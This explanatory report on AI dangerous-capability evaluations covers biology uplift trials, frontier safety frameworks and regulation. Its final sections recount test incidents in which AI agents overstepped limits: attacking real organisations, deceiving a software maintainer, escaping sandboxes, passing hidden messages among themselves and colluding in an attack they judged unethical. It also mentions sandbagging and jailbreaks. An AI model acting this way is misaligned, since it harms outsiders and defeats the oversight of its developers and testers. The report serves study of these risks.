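METR's trials with software developers compared people's work with and without AI. Evaluators use the same design when they worry about people misusing a model, mainly in biology and chemistry. In these fields, a person still has to get materials and do laboratory work, so the danger depends on how much the model adds to what that person could already do, which evaluators call uplift.

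Safety researchers use "uplift" for help that may create or increase a risk, while others use it for any gain in human performance, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper recommends that, instead of using the word, researchers state the AI system, the outcome, the people who took part, and what they are compared with.

### Calculating uplift

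Suppose researchers give 100 novices the same laboratory task. They randomly choose 50 to work with the internet alone and 50 to work with the internet and a model, so the groups should be about equally able. Five people succeed in the first group and nine in the second. The success rates are 10% and 18%, and the uplift is the difference:

18% − 10% = 8 percentage points.

Many studies report a ratio instead. Here the second success rate is 1.8 times the first. The odds ratio compares the number of successes per failure in each group:

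(9/41) / (5/45) ≈ 2.0.

An odds ratio is hard to interpret without the baseline success rate. An odds ratio of 5 could mean that success rose from 1% to about 5%, or from 40% to about 77%.

The difference of 8 points could also be luck. Its standard error, which measures how much such a difference varies by chance, is

√(0.10 × 0.90/50 + 0.18 × 0.82/50) ≈ 0.069, or 6.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the result, from about −5.5 to 21.5 points. This range includes zero, so the researchers would report no statistically significant effect. If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 39% of such trials.

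But the model may help as much as it seems to. A true uplift of 8 percentage points would mean 80 more successes if 1,000 people tried the task. A trial with 50 people in each group would detect an effect of that size only about one time in five, and researchers would need nearly 300 people in each group to detect it four times in five. A small trial that finds no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless.

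### Choosing the comparison

Most studies compare how much a model helps with how much the internet alone does. This directly tests a claim by early sceptics of biological risk from AI. They argued that an attacker could learn nothing from a model that a search engine couldn't find. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, by contrast, Jasper Götting of SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, described a stark difference between getting all the information in one answer and searching for the pieces yourself, probably without finding them.

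Uplift can also be measured against an earlier model. Suppose 10% of novices succeed with the internet, 16% with last year's model and 18% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 8 percentage points over the internet but only 2 over its predecessor. The larger number measures how much AI has changed the danger overall, and the smaller one measures what releasing the new model would add. A company that compared each model only with the previous one could raise the success rate by 20 points over ten releases without finding an uplift of more than 2 points at any of them.

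### Knowledge tests

The easiest evidence to collect comes from comparing a model's score on a set of questions with experts' scores, but this doesn't measure how much the model helps a person. The best-known example is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, from 2025, which asks about practical problems in virology experiments. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports that the test has 322 questions, that about three dozen leading experts averaged 22% on parts of it, and that the latest models score between 55% and 61%.

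The experts did better than the 22% figure suggests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes the format of this type of test: each question lists between four and ten statements, and people must pick out all the correct ones. Someone who guesses has a 1 in 16 chance of being right with four statements and about a 1 in 1,000 chance with ten. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

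In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on a test of questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026). Scores like this influenced companies' decisions to add protections. But the test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. That report lists 279 questions in the full test but uses only the 107 that don't need images, so scores from different companies may not be comparable.

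The UK's AI Security Institute found that models had a similar lead over experts on its own private questions. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than people with doctorates on questions about experiments that had gone wrong. Earlier that year, models beat experts for the first time on questions that included laboratory photographs.

A newer kind of biological test measures what AI agents can do on their own. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test in which agents try to recreate specialised biology software from limited published information. Some developers withhold details of such software to prevent misuse, but this would be less effective if agents could work out the missing details.

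Zhang and colleagues measured how much models helped novices on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people without a science background answered short questions over two months, switching between working with only the internet and working with model assistance. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did longer tasks under just one of these conditions. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks, and those with model assistance could consult several models from mid-2025.

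Overall, the odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. Novices with models also beat experts on two of the three other tests that had expert scores. These results are strong evidence that models help people answer such questions, although only ten people took the short-answer tests.

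Novices using models often scored lower than the models did alone, so they weren't getting all the help the models could give. Models gave no measurable benefit on one of the eight sets, a virology design task on which novices scored 58% without them and 53% with them. Zhang and colleagues suspect this was because they had given everyone, including the comparison group, the scientific paper behind the task, which left less for a model to add.

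### Written plans

In a written-plan study, people write out how they would do something dangerous and experts judge whether it would work. The first two well-known studies of this kind came out in early 2024. In OpenAI's trial with biologists and students, access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, and neither gain was statistically significant. RAND, an American research organisation, had 15 teams plan a biological attack, some with a language model and some without, and found no significant difference in how workable the plans were. Both studies used models from 2023, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

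A much larger Amazon study, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, July 2026), had 527 participants. Most had taken at least one relevant course but had not finished a degree in the subject. They played a fictional attacker and planned a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. One group used a search engine, another used an unreleased Amazon model, and a third wrote a plan with a search engine and revised it with the model the next day. Experts who didn't know which plans involved the model scored each plan at least four times.

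Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if the improvement was statistically significant, was at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. The model produced material uplift only in the radiological plans, not in biology or chemistry.

Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as at least expert-level in 19% of the biological cases and 69% of the chemical ones. A model can evidently give expert-level instruction without making people's plans much better than the ones they write with a search engine, which is a good reason to measure uplift as well as the quality of the answers.

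The standard was strict, however. In chemistry, the model improved some practical aspects of revised plans but not of new ones, which didn't meet it. Each field had only about 45 people per group, so the study could have missed smaller effects. Amazon might reasonably have set a less strict standard if it was more worried about missing a danger than raising a false alarm.

The AI Security Institute got a very different result in virology. Non-experts using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment) compared with people using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The institute also had some model-written protocols carried out in a laboratory to check that its scoring identified protocols that work.

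The two results are compatible because the studies used different tasks, models and standards. Both tested only written work, but the institute's participants had to write one set of scientific instructions, while Amazon's had to plan everything from obtaining materials to avoiding the police.

### A trial in the laboratory

Before 2026, the published trials of practical laboratory work were short or had ten participants or fewer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, which the nonprofit Active Site ran from June to August 2025. This trial remains the main evidence on whether models help novices with physical laboratory work.

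The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks based on the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They had a fully equipped laboratory and safety training, but nobody taught them the techniques. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from.

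The main outcome, chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. So the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. Outside experts and forecasters had predicted 12% and 27%. At the internet group's actual success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, the effect in the example with 50 people per group.

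The other results lean towards a modest benefit:

- On growing cells, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. Those with models succeeded about six days earlier.
- Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps. A larger share of the group with models completed 21 of them.
- An analysis combining the tasks estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability of any benefit is about 86%.

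Hong and colleagues devised the combined analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome. Together, the results suggest that models from mid-2025 helped novices somewhat, and make a very large effect on a typical task unlikely. They don't show that novices could do the whole job. The participants didn't have to set up a laboratory or obtain materials, and the researchers had simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks.

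### Whether test scores carry over

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why a model's high score on a knowledge test may not turn into practical help. Experts write the test questions in precise technical language, but a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong. Laboratory work also involves tacit knowledge, the skill people get from practice and watching others. Participants with and without models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped them.

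The trial partly supports the objection. The participants had models that outscored most experts on virology questions, but access to them produced no measurable gain in the main outcome. A prediction of uplift based on the test scores would have been far too high.

Something other than lack of practice may have held the novices back. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) went back to the conversations and laboratory notebooks to see how much such answers mattered. They focused on a task that began with choosing materials and a method, which participants could do entirely on a computer.

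Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 people with access to models had used both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt. Of those, 12 (41%) completed the task. The original analysis had counted 56 people as having chosen the right materials, and because only 12 of them (21%) completed the task, the practical work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested several materials, right and wrong, and then used the wrong ones.

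Of the 60 people who requested materials, 29 chose correctly, and 12 of those finished. If all 60 had chosen correctly and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have finished. The true gain would probably be smaller, since those who chose well may also have been better in the laboratory. Better advice alone would not have been enough for everyone, because 17 of the 29 failed even with the right materials and method.

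Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how much current models could help a novice, and no published laboratory trial has repeated the experiment with them.

*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) goes further and argues that biosecurity specialists risk relying too much on attackers' inexperience, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. One result from the trial supports this argument, as more than half of the novices managed to grow cells with only the internet, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a mentor.

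It is also unclear whether using a model more makes a novice more successful. The AI Security Institute says that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model's help, and that those who interacted with it more were more likely to succeed. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship when the task was growing cells. Even a clear relationship would be hard to interpret, because more motivated participants might both ask more questions and work harder in the laboratory.

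All of this laboratory evidence concerns novices. Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques, so their trial can't show how much a model would help someone who already has laboratory skills. Trained biologists have less to learn, but they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. In OpenAI's 2024 study, they gained more than the students.

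## From test results to decisions

A company that knows how much its model helps novices, or how long a task its agents can finish, still has to decide whether to release the model and how well to protect it. Most leading developers link tests to these decisions with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer has said it will need stronger protections.

Developers publish these thresholds in policies often called frontier safety frameworks. METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Nine contained capability thresholds, and eight set conditions under which the company would stop developing a model.

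### Thresholds at three companies

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, has four thresholds. A model crosses one if it can:

- significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe
- stand in for one of the world's few leading specialists, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as harmful as COVID-19
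- plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier, because people rely on it heavily, give it access to sensitive systems, and might not notice what it was doing
- automate AI research or speed it up dramatically

Anthropic would consider the last threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if the pace of progress doubled, AI's help plausibly explained much of the doubling, and the pace seemed likely to rise further. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. For example, if computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, their combined effect grows 9-fold. At double the pace, it would grow 9², or 81-fold.

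In the versions that METR compared, OpenAI tracks biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, with two thresholds for each. A model reaches "High" if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and OpenAI then needs safeguards before release. A model reaches "Critical" if it opens up a new kind of route, and OpenAI then also needs safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. Google DeepMind has Critical Capability Levels for weapons, hacking, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and misalignment. At these levels, it thinks a model without further protections could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Anthropic's current list has no separate threshold for hacking.

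The biology thresholds describe uplift, and several use a fixed baseline. OpenAI compares a novice who has the model with one who has only the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI, while the baseline for Anthropic's threshold for new weapons is access to only the best models of 2023. Measured against a fixed baseline, small gains from one model to the next add up.

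These definitions describe what a model could do in the world rather than how it scores on tests, so someone has to judge whether a set of scores means the model has reached a threshold. Anthropic's first policy specified tests in advance, but the company dropped this approach in October 2024, partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one beforehand.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make that judgement and decide what to do about it. Anthropic publishes its reasoning in a risk report every three to six months. If the report relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little risk given those of its rivals, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat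 models behind the thresholds. But Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that the twelve companies' frameworks often don't make clear who has the final say or a veto.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original policy committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability threshold. Version 3.0 removed that commitment in February 2026. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, argued that stopping while others continued could make the world less safe by letting the least careful companies set the pace.

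Anthropic now lists the protections it plans to provide regardless of what its rivals do, and separately recommends stronger ones for the whole industry. It commits to delaying a model that crosses the AI research threshold if Anthropic has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It also commits to a delay if every competitor with such a model has strong protections that Anthropic hasn't matched. Both conditions require evidence about competitors that Anthropic admits it will often lack. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the change broke promises on which many people had based important decisions.

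### The premises of the inability argument

ARC Evals had hoped that evaluations would support a simple argument, that a model is safe enough because it can't do the dangerous thing. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The harm requires some ability, C.
2. The test is easier than C, so a model with C would pass it.
3. The testers got about as much out of the model as an attacker could.
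4. The model failed the test.
5. The gap between the model's ability and C will last until the next test.

If all five premises are true, the model can't cause the harm before the next test. The argument gives no reason to think the model is safe if any premise is false, but a false premise doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

Experts support the first premise by looking for bottlenecks, the steps that an attacker can't do without. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives the example of laboratory skill: if novices lack it and the model can't supply it, they can't make a biological weapon. The premise fails if there is an easier route, or if an accomplice can do the difficult part. Biosecurity researchers disagree about whether laboratory skill is a bottleneck, and Jia and colleagues think the simplest routes need only basic skills. Testers can avoid relying on a bottleneck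 by simulating most of an attack and measuring how much the model helps, but such trials are slow and need many participants.

METR designed its 2023 replication tasks to satisfy the second premise by making each one easier than surviving on the internet unaided. A test can violate the premise by accident if it contains a faulty task or lacks a tool that an attacker would have. A test that is too hard also violates it. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol failed every run of AISI's Zero Energy range, but this doesn't show that it couldn't take over an ordinary company with old software and few defences.

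The third premise depends on elicitation. Anthropic's public history of its policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an admission from October 2024 that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, including having the model reason step by step and picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had underestimated the models by much. It now aims to match the effort it expects from attackers, which is sensible but requires guessing who they are.

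The fourth premise seems like a plain observation, but a model may fail a few times by chance or underperform deliberately.

The fifth premise is a forecast. Anthropic originally wanted a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in effective computing power. A year later, it reported that its tests in one area were not designed to establish such a buffer, and that no available technique could predict one with confidence. It switched to informal estimates and extended the maximum interval between full assessments from three months to six.

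METR's time-horizon results suggest how far below the dangerous level a model must score for the result to cover the models its developer builds over the next six months. If the length of task that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 in three months and about 3.2 in six. On a test scored by task length, today's best model would therefore have to fall short of the dangerous level by more than a factor of three.

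### Saturation and the cost of harder tests

The inability argument works only if models fail the tests, and they stop failing as they improve. Lee describes this happening with MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering subjects from law to astronomy. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Since 2024, leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so scores can hardly rise further.

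Once a test is saturated, it shows only that a model can do at least what the test requires, so it can no longer support an argument about what the model can't do.

METR's time-horizon test saturates differently. Its estimates become unstable, as the one for Claude Mythos Preview did. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have changed the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 to 8 hours or 20 hours.

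Testers can add harder tasks, but they need people to attempt them to establish how long they take. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and many programmers would have to leave their jobs to make time for it. Suppose testers want two successful human attempts at each of fifty 32-hour tasks. That is

50 × 2 × 32 = 3,200 hours.

If only about half of attempts succeed, as in METR's first study, the testers may have to pay for 6,400 hours. At $160 an hour for specialists, that comes to just over $1 million, not counting the cost of writing the tasks. New tests also take months to build, and models may saturate them by the time the tests are ready, as happened with Zero Energy.

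When a model scores too high for a company's tests to rule out a dangerous ability, the company has to rely more on people's opinions. By February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to rule out the ability to automate an entry-level researcher's job. Anthropic surveyed 16 of its researchers, who said the model couldn't do it. They knew the job in more detail than a benchmark could capture, but they also worked for the company that wanted to release the model. Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out this ability with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments it needed were more subjective than it would like. It concluded that the model was below the threshold for this ability, but still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

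### Two thresholds that Anthropic struggled to judge

In May 2025, Anthropic could no longer rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would help novices make biological weapons, though it hadn't proved that the model could. It released the model with stricter protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which no earlier Anthropic model had needed. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes Kaplan as saying that, according to the company's modelling, someone might be able to make something like COVID or a more dangerous flu.

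The ASL-3 protections include classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers for dangerous content. Anthropic also pays people who find jailbreaks (ways to get around these protections) and has tightened security to prevent theft of the model.

Anthropic still needed an inability argument, but now for ASL-4, the next level up. It said it had ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needed that level of protection. In 2023, Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4, including the tests that would warn of it, before reaching ASL-3. Obsolete pointed out that Anthropic had published the thresholds but not the detailed tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked.

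On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger came from large numbers of people getting unrestricted access, which was more likely through a jailbreak than theft by an employee. The reasoning is plausible, but changing the standard days before having to meet it invites suspicion. Adding protections without proof of danger was still the cautious choice, and it meant that the decision didn't depend on an inconclusive test.

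The threshold for AI research proved harder to apply. In July 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold's definition to exclude a constant or slowing pace of progress, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version of Anthropic's report implied a speedup of 1.97 times, just under the doubling in the definition. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed the threshold.

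On 10 November, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned sale of shares that it had met the threshold. A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, because the filing based its conclusion on the company's overall progress and the models it expected to build. Deciding early makes sense for this threshold, since benchmark scores rise only after the faster research has happened. But outsiders can't check the forecasts, which were among the material that Anthropic removed from METR's study of the company.

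Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop training models. It plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or models. It must get an outside review of any heavily redacted risk report that covers a model past the threshold.

### Arguments from safeguards and alignment

A developer that can't show that a model lacks an ability can argue that its protections would prevent harm, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Stelling and colleagues call these control arguments and alignment arguments.

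Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument in its case about misaligned models. It argues that the models are unlikely to be very capable of acting covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring and other protections would probably prevent catastrophic harm from several kinds of misalignment. It also lists limitations, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities may change suddenly as they get larger. Either problem could weaken several parts of the case at once.

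Testers can check the premises of arguments from safeguards. If a company relies on classifiers to stop people from getting help with weapons, testers have to show that attackers can't reliably get round them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company built an automated system for finding jailbreaks. It compared the system's results with those of people who had tried to defeat its biological-weapons classifiers for rewards between April and September. Anthropic concluded that it had met its goal of matching or beating the participants' combined results. This is better evidence than a few failed attacks, but it doesn't show how many jailbreaks both the system and the participants missed. Classifiers also don't stop someone who has stolen the model, so the argument needs evidence about security too.

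Alignment tests can also prevent a release. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that the problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. That model succeeded in every run of Zero Energy, so OpenAI can't credibly argue that it is unable to attack networks like the one in that test. The case for releasing it has to depend on its behaviour and OpenAI's safeguards.

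### Outside assessors inside the companies

Outsiders need to see a company's monitoring, security and unreleased models to check these arguments, and companies have started to give some of them access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees company computers, office space and access to internal systems. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the six can see roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture.

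Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what was removed. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that the company encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues. Anthropic compares the arrangement to the way regulators station inspectors permanently in large banks, but METR, unlike those inspectors, has no legal authority over the company.

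Anthropic is developing three levels of access for its assessors, and only METR has the highest. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, has the lowest and needs Anthropic's permission to publish. Assessors at the middle level will get more information than those at the lowest and be able to publish without approval, subject to redactions.

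In mid-November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Outsiders with access to private data can discover that a company's public account is too optimistic, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's August report. That review was a separate project that began before Anthropic had embedded assessors, but embedded assessors may be able to do the same. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer still decide whether to release a model, and an assessor can influence that decision only by persuading them, their colleagues or the public.

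### What the law requires in December 2026

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice. Signatories must define measurable levels of risk based on what a model can do. At least one level has to be higher than the model has reached, so a company whose model reaches the top level has to define another.

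Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to evaluate models itself and restrict their sale, The Next Web reported. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework, explain how they define and assess their thresholds, and follow the framework. It doesn't prescribe particular tests. Stelling and colleagues report fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, but say it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines make a company's promises enforceable, at least in principle, but they also give the company a reason to promise less, since it writes the framework and can revise it.

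New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. The audits start in 2028.

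Federal testing in the United States is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models by agreement with their developers. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI have also signed a White House agreement to conduct independent evaluations. NDTV reports that the Trump administration has encouraged companies to police themselves. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would make testing, auditing and embedded evaluators compulsory and limit how fast companies can improve their models.

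### Whether companies can judge themselves

Companies write the thresholds, run most of the tests and decide what the results mean, and they lose money if they delay a model. At Anthropic, two co-founders, Amodei and Responsible Scaling Officer Sam McCandlish, were responsible for judging whether the company had met its AI research threshold while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how far the frameworks constrain the companies that write them. They scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept.

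These scores measure written commitments, which a company may exceed or ignore in practice. The standard is demanding for a young industry, but a company that combined the best practices from all twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so the difficulty of the problem can't fully explain the low scores. The study predates Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its framework, which removed the commitment to pause.

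Some decisions have gone against the companies' commercial interests. Anthropic added protections to Claude Opus 4 without proof that the model needed them, and OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. METR, which had access to private data, agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Anthropic's July models was low. The companies' tests do affect what they release, but outsiders can seldom tell whether worse results would have changed a company's decision, because the thresholds are vague and much of the evidence is private.

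Embedded assessors can examine some of the evidence that companies keep private. METR doesn't accept payment from the companies it assesses, and Anthropic's policy bars reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the choice of reviewer. But Anthropic and OpenAI still choose whom to let in, and experts told Reuters that this raised concerns about the assessors' independence. An assessor that depends on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it, even if the company doesn't pay it. The European Commission doesn't need a company's invitation, and it can restrict a model's sale against the company's wishes.

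## Harm caused by the tests themselves

To find out the most a model can do, testers turn off the safeguards that normally stop it from helping with attacks, and give it an attacker's tools, hard problems and a large token budget. This makes the score more informative but the test riskier, because the model is least restricted before anyone knows how capable it is. Shevlane and colleagues warned in 2023 that tests could do harm by creating false confidence. In 2026, agents in several cyber tests attacked people and organisations outside the tests.

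### AISI's cyber test

In July 2026, AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one, using seven models in 122 runs. It had turned off the developers' misuse classifiers and given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

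Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions across 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in 1 of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor comparison of the two models because the runs weren't independent. One agent left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 deceived real people while trying to get malicious code into a public software project. The project's maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

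AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped every run within about an hour. By then the activity had been going on for three days, because AISI had no monitor watching the test itself. AISI named several contributing factors:

- The agents kept pursuing their goal when the intended routes failed.
- The task was hard, and faulty instructions in some runs made agents believe that it had no solution within the rules.
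- Internet access was open, and AISI had not reconsidered that risk quickly enough as models improved.
- Nobody had told the agents not to target or deceive outsiders. AISI had not thought it clear that models with alignment training needed telling.

Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* adds the disabled safeguards to this list. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the outcome "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and the missing classifiers. The set-up explains why such attacks were possible, but not why agents took no such action in the other 112 runs. Faulty instructions are also only part of the explanation, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

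### Anthropic's four break-ins

Anthropic's incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises that Irregular had built. The prompts said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, and they set no limits on where it could look for the flag. But Claude did have internet access, which Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

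| Model | Who was affected | How the model regarded its target |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | A third party, including one person whose details it saw | As part of the exercise |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | A company with the same name as the fictional target | As a real company that was part of the exercise |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran its malicious software, one of them at a security company | As simulated |
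| Internal research model | A company unconnected to the exercise | As simulated, until it realised otherwise and stopped |

The Opus 4.7 case did the most damage, by Anthropic's first assessment. The model reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* (2026) reports that in the Opus 4.6 case, the model accidentally broke its own target, tried eight times to leave the task and couldn't, and then looked for other ways to finish.

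Anthropic started looking for such cases only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident on 21 July. It reviewed 141,006 runs and, within two days, found three break-ins. The two victims it could initially reach had not noticed the break-ins. The search had missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth case in August while gathering records for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

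The first three break-ins involved six runs, or about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. If a developer tested for such behaviour with 1,000 runs and it appeared at that rate, the chance of seeing it even once would be

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^1000 ≈ 4%.

The rate depends heavily on the exercise, and four of the six runs used the same one. Still, behaviour this rare can easily go undetected in an alignment evaluation and then appear in capability tests, which companies run many thousands of times.

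### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment while working on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal research model drove most of the activity. The agents were supposed to have no internet access and no contact with each other, but they could all reach a shared service for installing software. They used it to leave each other messages, and they reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in it.

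*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly looking for clues about how the test was scored. The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical. Most of those active at the time still joined quickly, though a few refused.

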